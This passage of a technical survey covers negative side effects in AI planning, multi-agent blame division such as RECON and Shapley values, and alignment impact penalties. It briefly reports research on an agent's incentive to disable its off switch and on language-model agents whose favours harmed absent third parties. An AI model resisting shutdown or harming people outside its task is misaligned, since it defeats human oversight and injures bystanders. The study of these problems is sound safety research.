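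Much of this work focuses on errors that stop a planner from finding a valid plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a domain can follow the rules of PDDL and still be unsolvable because of missing objects, misused predicates or incomplete initial facts. Omitting a side effect, such as dirt on the rug, is not an error of this kind, because the planner can still find a valid plan.

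Domain repair can also miss the dirtying of the rug. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), language models correct a faulty domain, and test plans specify which action sequences should reach the goal and which should fail at a certain step. If no test plan depends on a clean rug, a domain in which pushing never dirties the rug can pass every test. The instructions also forbid the models to introduce new predicates, so they can't add one for the rug. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) holds actions learned from data to a stricter standard, an exact match with the original domain, which its program achieved in 56 of 70 runs. Such a match would include the dirtying of the rug if the original domain did.

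A language model can also add safeguards to a human-written domain. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) keeps such a domain fixed and uses a language model to supply extra preconditions and subgoals while the robot plans or acts. The model could presumably suggest covering the rug before the first push, if the domain has an action for that.

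*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) partly answers the call for benchmarks. It adds danger fluents to PDDL and represents harm as an effect that occurs only under certain conditions, so the same push could be safe on a bare floor and harmful on a rug. Each of its 12,279 tasks includes the harm in its description, so the benchmark can test whether a planner avoids known dangers, but not whether a language model would include the danger when writing a domain itself.

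A perfect domain model does not fix an incomplete goal. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models a robot's planning model, a person's mistaken version of it and the plan that the person expected, then asked for all the person's goals, including unstated ones. None of the models asked a question without being told to. The best model found 75% of the hidden goals in a domain about planetary rovers and 55% in one about satellites, but it named exactly the right set in only 56% and 15% of the problems. Prompting the models to ask questions greatly improved their answers in some domains, but the "person" who replied was another language model that knew all the goals. A real person might not mention a goal they had never thought about, even when asked. The models tested had between 24 and 70 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

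## Side effects that several agents cause together, since 2022

Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe warehouse robots that move shelves. Each robot's model contains everything it needs for its job, and one robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without getting in anybody's way. When several do so at once, they block people's access, a problem that testing the robots one at a time would not reveal.

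In the work of Klassen, Alamdari and their colleagues, one acting agent adapts its plan to protect the others. In the warehouse, however, all the robots act at once, and any of them could yield. A social law that allows only one large shelf into the corridor at a time would keep it open, but whoever wrote the law would have to foresee the blockage.

### One penalty for many robots

Without the blockage, planning for the warehouse would be easy. Researchers model it as a decentralized MDP, in which each agent chooses its own actions. To simplify the problem, they assume that each robot's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that the total reward is the sum of the rewards from the robots' separate tasks. The planner can then solve a separate MDP for each robot. If 25 robots have 100 possible states each, it deals with 2,500 states in all.

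The blockage adds a joint penalty, a single number that depends on what all the robots do. Suppose the corridor takes 10 steps and a detour takes 14, and two robots incur a penalty of 6 if they are in the corridor together. The best solution is for only one of them to take the detour. If each assumes that the other will use the corridor, both take the detour and one wastes four steps. If each assumes that the other will stay out, both enter the corridor and block it. Planning for all the robots together could avoid both outcomes, but 25 robots with 100 states each have 100²⁵, or 10⁵⁰, joint states.

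### Coordinating with neighbours

Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, made the problem smaller by assuming that only small groups of robots cause side effects together. The designer supplies an interaction graph that lists these groups, and the joint penalty is the sum of the groups' penalties:

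R(s, a) = Σ R_g(s_g, a_g),

where s_g and a_g are the states and actions of the robots in group g. In one of their test problems, robots push boxes in adjacent areas, and some surfaces make a loud noise if neighbours push at the same time. The penalty for the noise is 10.

The robots learn by trial and error in a simulator, as follows:

1. Each robot learns the value of its actions for its own task, independently of the others.
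2. It discards the actions that would lose too much on the task, given its slack, and sends its neighbours a list of the rest.
3. One member of each group keeps a table of the expected penalties for the group's joint actions.
4. Before every move, the robots exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the lowest total penalty.

The last step is a distributed constraint optimization problem, in which several agents choose values that together give the best total. The penalties come from a person who approves or rejects joint actions, and a random forest extends these answers to new situations. Choudhury and colleagues assumed that the person makes no mistakes.

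The experiments used teams of four to seven robots. For comparison, other robots learned without communicating, with each group's penalty split equally among its members. The coordinated robots caused fewer side effects at every team size. Their best result was a 90% reduction with seven robots. Those seven used about 36% of their slack on average, compared with 46% for the robots that did not communicate.

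The researchers could not use the 2020 algorithm for choosing the slack, because it works only for side effects that the robot can avoid completely. In a team, it is hard to determine which effects those are, since robots that coordinate may avoid damage that one robot could not avoid alone.

The method does not scale well. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot that may or may not be pushing a box has 50 states. With four actions per robot, the table has 40,000 entries for a group of two and 1.6 billion for a group of four. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected the approach for large teams because distributed constraint optimization becomes intractable. A fixed list of small groups also doesn't suit the warehouse, where any of a hundred robots might meet in the corridor. Choudhury and colleagues left the problem of groups that change over time to future work.

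### Dividing the penalty into blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method lets the robots plan separately again. A central program converts the joint penalty into an individual penalty for each robot:

1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task. The researchers call this its naive policy.
2. A monitor calculates the joint penalty that these policies produce together. If it is within a set tolerance, the robots keep their policies.
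3. Otherwise a blame resolver divides the penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again with its task as the first priority and its share of the penalty as the second.

The algorithm for the division is called RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. It estimates each robot's contribution by comparing the actual situation with others that the robot could have produced.

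When the blame resolver considers alternatives to a robot's situation, it changes only the shared features that the robot controls, because the penalty in this model depends only on shared features that robots can change. The sizes and locations of the shelves that the robots are moving are features of this kind. A robot's position is a local feature, which belongs to that robot alone, and ocean currents are a shared feature that no robot can change. For a robot in the corridor with a large shelf, the resolver calculates the penalty if the same robot stood in the same place with a smaller shelf. It ignores situations that the robots could never reach from their starting state.

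This comparison measures only the robot's contribution. A robot that must deliver a particular large shelf can't exchange it for a small one, so when it replans, it can only change how it moves.

The blame for robot i in joint state s takes two formulas:

b_i(s) = ½ [R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

B_i(s) = R(s) × b_i(s) / Σ b_j(s)

R(s) is the current joint penalty, and R* is the highest joint penalty possible in any state. The minimum is over the alternatives s′ for robot i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The difference R(s) − min R(s′) is the amount by which the robot could have reduced the penalty. It can be negative if all the robot's alternatives are worse, so the first formula rescales it to a positive range. The second formula divides R(s) in proportion to the results, and the shares always add up to R(s).

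Suppose that the highest possible penalty is 10 and the current one is 6. Robot A could lower it to 2, and robot B could lower it to 5. Ignoring ε, the calculation is:

| | Possible reduction | b | Blame B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 6 − 2 = 4 | ½ (10 + 4) = 7 | 6 × 7/12.5 = 3.36 |
| Robot B | 6 − 5 = 1 | ½ (10 + 1) = 5.5 | 6 × 5.5/12.5 = 2.64 |

Robot A could have reduced the penalty four times as much as robot B, but its blame is only about 27% higher, because the rescaling adds 10 to both.

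### Blame for a robot that could change nothing

If there is also a robot C whose alternatives would all leave the penalty at 6, C's possible reduction is zero and its b is ½ × 10 = 5. The sum rises to 17.5, and the blame becomes 2.40 for A, 1.89 for B and 1.71 for C. C therefore gets more than a quarter of the blame, although it could not have reduced the penalty.

The effect is larger in a big team. Suppose two of a hundred robots block the corridor, either of them could lower the penalty from 6 to 0, and the other 98 can't affect it. The two robots have b = 8 each and the others have b = 5 each, so the 98 bystanders together receive about 97% of the blame, which is plainly unfair as a judgment of who is responsible.

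It is less harmful for planning. The robots that could have reduced the penalty most still have the most blame, so a program that uses the ranking to choose which robots plan again will pick the right two first. Each robot also compares only its own options, so a small share of blame can still make it avoid the corridor. But a bystander's blame applies to the state it happened to be in, so a bystander that plans again may take a pointless detour to avoid that state.

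The rescaling helps when no robot could have prevented the damage alone. Suppose two large shelves are enough to block the corridor, and three robots are in it, each carrying one. If any one robot had carried a smaller shelf, the other two would still have blocked the way. The possible reduction is therefore zero for each robot, and without the added constant, none would receive blame or have a reason to change. RECON adds the constant and so gives each robot a third of the penalty.

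### Difference rewards and Shapley values

Credit assignment means dividing a joint result among the agents that produced it. A common method is the difference reward, which gives each agent the team's result with all agents present minus the result without that agent. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method to reward each agent for how much it improves the team's coverage of a set of landmarks, and attributes the difference reward to Wolpert and Tumer (2001).

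An agent's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the amount the agent adds to the result when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first determine how much blame a group deserves and then use the Shapley value to divide it among the members.

The next table compares the methods for a corridor where two or more large shelves incur a penalty of 6 and one incurs none. The highest penalty anywhere in the warehouse is 10. For the first two methods, "without" a robot means that its shelf is replaced with a small one.

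| Robots in the corridor | Difference reward | Shapley value | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| two with large shelves | 6 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| three with large shelves | 0 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| two with large shelves, one with a small shelf | 6, 6 and 0 | 3, 3 and 0 | 2.29, 2.29 and 1.43 |

The difference reward assigns the robots twice the actual penalty in the first case and none in the second. The Shapley value gives a sensible result in all three cases, but calculating it exactly means considering every subset of the team, about 34 million for 25 robots and about 10³⁰ for 100. RECON considers one robot at a time, so the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

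### What a fair division would require

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, worked out which properties different methods can have. They considered agents that cooperate but earn less than the best possible joint reward, and looked for a way to divide the shortfall. Their requirements include:

- Validity: the total blame is no more than the shortfall.
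- Efficiency: the total blame equals the shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that contributes nothing to it gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: while the others keep their policies, an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team.

They proved that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. The Shapley value has the first three, so it lacks performance monotonicity. An agent that plans to reduce its blame might therefore do better with a policy that is worse for the team. In one of their tests, an agent could override its partner's moves but was penalized for doing so. Under the Shapley value, this agent's blame was not at its lowest when it had a correct model of its partner and acted optimally on that model.

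In another test, four agents all chose the wrong action, and at least m of them had to change for the team to succeed. The researchers compared the Shapley value with four other methods, three of which are in the table below. Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have gained for the team by changing its own policy alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every subset of the other agents the same weight. Average participation, which they invented, takes the shortfall that each group of agents could have recovered and shares it among the members that make a difference. By the definitions, the total blame as a percentage of the shortfall is:

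| Agents that had to change (m) | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 73 |
| 3 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 33 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 7 |

Average participation never assigns too much blame and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves most of the shortfall unexplained when many agents have to change together. Triantafyllou and colleagues concluded that no method is best for every purpose.

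They did not examine RECON, which came later and divides the penalty in a single state, whereas they divided the shortfall of whole policies. If we apply their requirements to RECON anyway, it satisfies efficiency and symmetry but not invariance, as robot C showed. It does not gain performance monotonicity in exchange. Suppose the penalty is 6, A could lower it only to 5, and B could lower it to 0. A's blame is 2.44. If A makes its improvement and neither robot can then lower the penalty further, they split the remaining 5 equally, and A's blame rises to 2.50.

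### Planning again

The blame from the first round covers only the situations the naive policies produced. A robot that changes its route to avoid blame may therefore cause a new side effect that its individual penalties don't include. Repeating the procedure after every change would take too long for large teams, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian also trained a program to predict blame in new situations from a few features. In the warehouse, the features are the shelf's size, its stage of processing and whether the robot is in a corridor. One version of the training data also included the alternatives the blame resolver had considered.

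A second difficulty is that each robot's penalty depends only on its own state. A robot with a large shelf in the corridor deserves blame only if others are there too, but its penalty is the same either way. If every robot planned again with such a penalty, they might all take the detour and leave the corridor empty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian avoid some of this waste by having only the robots with the most blame change their policies.

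### Simulations with up to a hundred robots

The method was tested in three simulated settings, with five problems in each. Underwater robots collected chemical samples and could damage coral if several of them carried samples near it. Kitchen robots made soup and had to keep the ingredients away from smelly garbage bins. Warehouse robots carried shelves through corridors that people also used.

In teams of 25 robots, the share that replanned ranged from 10% to 100%. RECON reduced the side effects substantially without changing most of the robots' policies. In some problems, some damage remained even when every robot replanned, because the robots put their tasks first. In larger tests, where half of the robots replanned, RECON and its two trained versions consistently had lower penalties than the other methods.

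One of these was a difference reward restricted to the same shared features. As printed, its formula compares the current penalty with the robot's worst alternative, whereas RECON uses the best one. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from how RECON divides the penalty. Another was the considerate reward of Alamdari and colleagues, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted for agents that act at the same time.

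The table shows the average time in minutes to solve a problem with 100 robots.

| Setting | Considerate reward | Difference reward | RECON | RECON trained with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Kitchen | 121.3 | 174.4 | 205.1 | 288 |
| Warehouse | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 19.0 |

The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. Nearly five hours is still a long time for a kitchen if the orders change during the day, but Choudhury and colleagues had tested at most seven robots.

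In these simulations, the penalty for N robots with a given harmful feature, such as a large shelf, is proportional to log(αN + 1), where α is a positive constant. The researchers chose a logarithm because an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. But a logarithm rises fastest at the beginning, so for any α one robot incurs at least half the penalty of two. With α = 1, for example, one robot incurs 0.69 and two incur 1.10. Taken literally, the formula contradicts the assumption that a robot on its own does negligible harm. The simulations therefore show that RECON can reduce a penalty that grows with the number of robots, but not that it can handle damage that begins only with the second robot.

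### Two real robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran a trial with two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots that made deliveries indoors. The layout made it impossible to avoid side effects completely. The researchers measured the percentage of states in which a side effect occurred:

| Method | States with side effects | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RECON trained with alternatives | 10.33% | 5.33 |
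| Difference reward | 38.86% | 6.73 |
| Naive policy | 40.33% | 5.42 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% | 4.77 |

The reduction of about three-quarters from the naive policy is far larger than the variation between runs, but the difference reward did not improve on the naive policy by more than that variation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say considerate reward did poorly because the joint penalty is small with only two robots, which makes each robot less cautious.

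However, the trial is weak evidence about joint side effects. According to Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page, the robots incurred a penalty when "either or both" crossed a marked location with a box. One robot could cause a side effect alone, so a method for single agents might have worked just as well. With only two robots, the trial also didn't test whether the program can find the few responsible members of a large team.

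### A penalty known in advance, and robots that obey it

RECON needs a monitor that can calculate the joint penalty for any combination of shelves and robots, even one that has not occurred. The designers can build this knowledge in, or the monitor can learn it from people. Learning it for a team takes many more examples than for a single robot, because a team of 25 has 300 possible pairs and 2,300 possible trios. A person teaching the monitor may also see only one end of the corridor and not notice that it is blocked. The robots start with no knowledge of the side effects, so if the monitor's model leaves out the people who use the corridor, no robot receives any blame.

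RECON also requires the robots to cooperate. In a warehouse that several companies share, one company's robots could ignore the blame assigned to them and keep using the corridor while the others took the detour. That company would gain from the emptier corridor, and RECON cannot enforce the penalty.

The assumption that robots don't affect each other's movements is doubtful in the case that motivates the method. If large shelves block a corridor for people, they probably also block it for other robots. A robot's progress then depends on where the others are, and the planner can no longer solve a separate MDP for each robot. Rustagi and Saisubramanian plan to extend the method to tasks that depend on each other more closely.

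Recent work on credit assignment has mostly divided the reward for a joint task rather than the blame for damage. In *COSAC* (2026), five simulated robots take turns placing parts and receive one reward for the finished assembly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates an agent's contribution by removing that agent while keeping the others the same, which avoids evaluating the many subsets of agents that the Shapley value requires. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025), by Triantafyllou and colleagues, uses the Shapley value to trace how the effect of one agent's action spreads through the later actions of others.

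Harm to people outside the team has also become a concern for agents built on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that 43.9% of the favours such agents did for each other harmed an absent third party. A penalty for this harm reduced the share to 24.1% but also made the agents help less. Feedback on what had caused the harm reduced the share to 20.7% without reducing help.

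## How planning research and alignment research on side effects relate

Planning researchers took the term "negative side effect" from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Alignment researchers mostly study agents that learn from rewards, and have developed their own methods for limiting side effects.

### Who cites whom

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cites McCarthy and Hayes as well as Weld and Etzioni, but makes little use of either paper. In a footnote, they remark that side effects seem related to the frame problem. They mention Weld and Etzioni only near the end, in a list of earlier calls for safety research, and add that the 1994 paper deals mainly with classical planning. Their own proposals for avoiding side effects don't include constraints that override the goal.

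*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) also mentions the frame problem in a single sentence. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains the connection, which is that listing everything an agent should leave unchanged is as impractical as listing everything an action leaves unchanged. The similarity doesn't go much further, because successor state axioms give a robot no reason to avoid a change.

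The 2020 paper cites McCarthy and Hayes but not Weld and Etzioni. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions neither pair in its review of prior work, though it discusses the planning method of Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which a robot asks which features it may change.

Planning researchers took ideas as well as the term "side effects" from alignment research. Klassen and colleagues say they were inspired by methods in which an agent preserves its own ability to reach states, earn other rewards or complete later tasks. They extended the idea to other agents' abilities, because a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it when shorter agents can't. Their review of related work covers social laws but not Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* cites neither that paper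 nor McCarthy and Hayes, and it cites a 2017 article by Thomas Dietterich for the ramification and qualification problems. The subject therefore seems to have returned to planning through machine learning rather than through earlier planning research. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) does cite McCarthy and Hayes, along with the alignment papers and the recent planning papers.

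### Impact penalties

An impact penalty is a charge for changing the world, which the designer subtracts from the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues write the total as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the task reward, s′ is a reference state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is a weight. The reference state may be the starting state, or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In their measure, relative reachability, d is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Turner and colleagues instead measure how much an action changes the reward the agent could earn on a set of other tasks, a method they call attainable utility preservation.

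### Different assumptions

The table compares these penalties with planning for agents whose models are incomplete.

| | Planning with incomplete models | Impact penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | undesired effect missing from the model | change from a reference state, or loss of options |
| Assumed cause | incomplete model | incomplete reward function |
| What the agent knows beforehand | how to do the task, but nothing about side effects | what it can reach or achieve, but not what people mind |
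| Severity | undesirable, not catastrophic | no fixed limit; irreversible damage is the main concern |
| Priority | task first, within a slack | task weighed against the penalty |
| Human's role | gives feedback or changes the surroundings | chooses the penalty and may correct the reward later |
| Tests | mostly grids with boxes, rugs and puddles | grids with boxes, vases and conveyor belts |

Suppose the model includes the dirt on the rug but the goal doesn't. Alignment researchers consider the dirt a standard side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues don't count it as a negative side effect, because their definition excludes effects the model predicts. Klassen and colleagues, who study incomplete goals, are closer to the alignment researchers here. In their paper on learned models, however, Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as a change in the real world, which includes changes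 the model fails to predict.

Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it after seeing the result. The agent should therefore avoid anything that would make the corrected reward harder to earn, even though it doesn't know what the correction will be. Their learning agent started without knowing how its actions affected its other options, but it needed 6,000 practice episodes per trial, mostly exploring at random. A real robot would have to do this training in a simulator.

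The fields also treat the task differently. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a weighted penalty to a strict constraint because an agent forbidden to do anything irreversible couldn't break eggs to make an omelette. Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer ranking the objectives because time and the cost of cleaning a rug are measured in different units.

### Two robots and one rug

These differences can lead to different routes through the small room. Suppose pushing is the robot's only action and the robot always shares the box's square. The box can be on any of six squares and the rug can be clean or dirty, but the rug can't be clean with the box on it, which leaves 11 states. The robot can reach all 11 at the start. Once the rug is dirty, the robot can reach only the other six, so it has lost 5/11, or about 45%, of its reachable states.

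Suppose each push costs one unit and β is 5. If the penalty applies once, when the rug gets dirty, crossing costs 2 + 5 × 0.45 = 4.25 and going around costs 4, so the robot goes around. By comparison, a robot that has learned from its owner's feedback has a slack of two pushes for the whole trip.

| Situation | Feedback and slack | Reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The owner minds the dirt | goes around | goes around |
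| The owner doesn't mind | crosses | goes around |
| The owner minds, and the robot can also wash rugs | goes around | crosses and leaves the dirt |
| The owner minds, but no fluent records the dirt | goes around | crosses |

In the third situation, the dirt takes away none of the robot's options because the robot could wash the rug later, but the penalty doesn't make it wash the rug. A version that also counts how long each state takes to reach would add a small penalty for the extra washing step, perhaps not enough to change the route. In the last situation, the robot can't distinguish the state with a clean rug from the state with a dirty one, so it calculates no loss. The robot with feedback can still learn to avoid the rug's square.

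### Objections to impact penalties

Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a robot may be penalized for every side effect, even welcome ones, because the measure doesn't account for people's preferences. For example, the robot goes around a rug nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues reply that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably protect the right one too. In their experiments, the agent avoided side effects with as few as five randomly generated reward functions. This is a reason to spare the vase, but it doesn't justify the detour around the rug. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest starting with such a measure and refining it with human feedback, which could correct this mistake.

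Krakovna and her colleagues themselves showed that the choice of reference state causes more trouble. In one of their test grids, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. A robot that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because nobody can restore that state once the person eats the sushi. By the same reasoning, the robot might block a visitor in muddy boots from crossing the rug.

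Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing removes that incentive but creates an incentive for the robot to undo its own work. In a second grid, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase breaks. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, and including a forecast of delayed effects in the comparison.

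Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues found a case in which this fails. An agent on its way to the store opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues went back to comparing with inaction from the beginning, the kind of reference state they had moved away from in 2018.

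Classical planning avoids part of this difficulty because it assumes that nothing changes unless the robot acts, so the starting state is the same as the state after doing nothing. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing changed fluents is a planning version of what Amodei and colleagues called a "very naive approach", but point out that it is less naive under this assumption. The difficulty would return if a housemate moved things while the robot was working.

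Relative reachability is also hard to compute outside grid worlds, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* notes. When Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task method on a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated it reduced side effects from three per episode to about one.

Finally, Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that weights need careful tuning and may give no guarantee about the task. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Reaching it also ended the episode and removed every other option, which brought a penalty equal to the weight λ. The total was 1 − λ, so an agent with a weight above 1 never finished.

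*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalizes attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions and tunes λ while the agent is operating. The statistical methods it uses for this guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. This limit is closer to the 2023 planning method that sets a threshold for how often each type of side effect may occur than to a slack, which limits the loss on the task but not the damage.

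### Objections to putting the task first

A robot that learns from feedback may have to do damage before anyone corrects it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. Correcting the function immediately afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. Even a robot that has learned the penalty will break the equipment if avoiding the damage would exceed the slack.

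The planning researchers reply that they consider only tolerable harm, and that developers generally test for catastrophic failures before releasing a product. This is a good reply when the harm is one muddy track on a rug, which is acceptable for the sake of the lesson. It is weaker for the vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair, because that danger was discovered only after the product was in use. If designers can't tell in advance whether the harm will be tolerable, they don't know whether the method is suitable.

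Human oversight also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that oversight alone is reliable, because what an agent learns depends on the variety of situations in which it receives feedback. A measure of lost options works without an observer, but only if the model has a fluent for whatever is lost. Klassen and colleagues mention an alternative from 2012 in which the planner offers several different plans and the user picks one. This requires neither a fluent nor prior damage, so an owner who saw a route across the rug could reject it even if the model contained nothing about dirt. However, checking every plan would take a lot of the owner's time.

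Alignment researchers also consider whether an agent would let people correct it. Turner and colleagues penalize the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, to reduce its incentive to disable its off switch. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed this test because it compared only one step at a time and underestimated the delayed effect. The box-pushing robot's model doesn't include an off switch or an owner, so the question doesn't arise there.

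### Seagulls and values

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* defines the value alignment problem as unsafe behaviour by an agent whose objective doesn't match human values. It accepts that such agents are more likely to cause negative side effects, but argues that a side effect does not prove that the objective is wrong. Its example is the self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls. The passengers also wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars didn't know that birds move when a car edges forward. The developers later supplied that knowledge.

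Amodei and colleagues distinguish accidents caused by a wrong objective from those in which the system would have behaved correctly if its beliefs had been perfect. The seagull case belongs in the second group, because the cars would have edged forward if they had had perfect beliefs. But the box-pushing robot would still cross the rug even if it knew about the dirt, because its reward depends only on time. In that respect the rug is a problem of objectives, although Saisubramanian and colleagues introduce it as a problem of models.

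The seagulls are also an odd example of a side effect, because the cars failed to reach their destination but damaged nothing on the way. A stronger example would be a car that had the right objective but harmed something through ignorance, like a robot that is asked to keep a rug clean and dirties it because its model predicts that the rug will stay clean.

The survey's other argument concerns side effects that a user may accept after learning they are unavoidable. In that case the robot's behaviour doesn't show whether its objective is right, since a robot whose objective included protecting the rug might have done the same. But if the user would rather leave the box where it is, a robot that puts its task first will deliver it anyway, and then its objective is at fault.

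The disagreement is partly about words. Amodei and colleagues list side effects under wrong objectives, so for them the seagulls are a different kind of accident. The survey defines side effects to include both kinds, so its claim is correct under its own definition but does not contradict theirs.

### Which changes count

Anyone who measures impact has to choose what to count, much as logicians had to choose fluents. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, whose state changes constantly if it includes the angle of the blades but stays the same if it records only that the fan is on.

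Counting reachable states instead of fluents doesn't solve this. Suppose the designer of the small room's model replaces "dirty" with three levels, light, medium and heavy, and each push onto the rug makes it one level dirtier. The model now has 23 possible states, five with a clean rug and 18 with a dirty one. After crossing once, the robot can no longer reach six of them, the five with a clean rug and the one with the box on a lightly soiled rug. The loss falls from 0.45 to 0.26. With β still at 5, crossing now costs 3.3 instead of 4.3, so the robot crosses the rug, although neither the rug nor the owner's wishes have changed.

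Research on ramifications also raises the question of whether indirect effects should count separately. If ten cups stand on the box and the model stores a position for every object, then, leaving aside the robot's own position, one push changes eleven stored positions. If the model instead stores what each cup stands on and derives the cups' positions from that, the same push changes only the box's stored position. Neither count is wrong, but a robot that minimizes the number of changes could choose different plans in the two models.

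Causal laws also determine which change an agent predicts. If the suitcase with two latches is modeled with only a state constraint, an agent estimating the impact of its action can't tell whether to count an opened lid or a dropped latch. An impact penalty also requires predicting what would happen without the action. If the model has no law that muddy boxes dirty rugs, the agent predicts that the rug will stay clean with or without the action, so the measured impact on the rug is zero.
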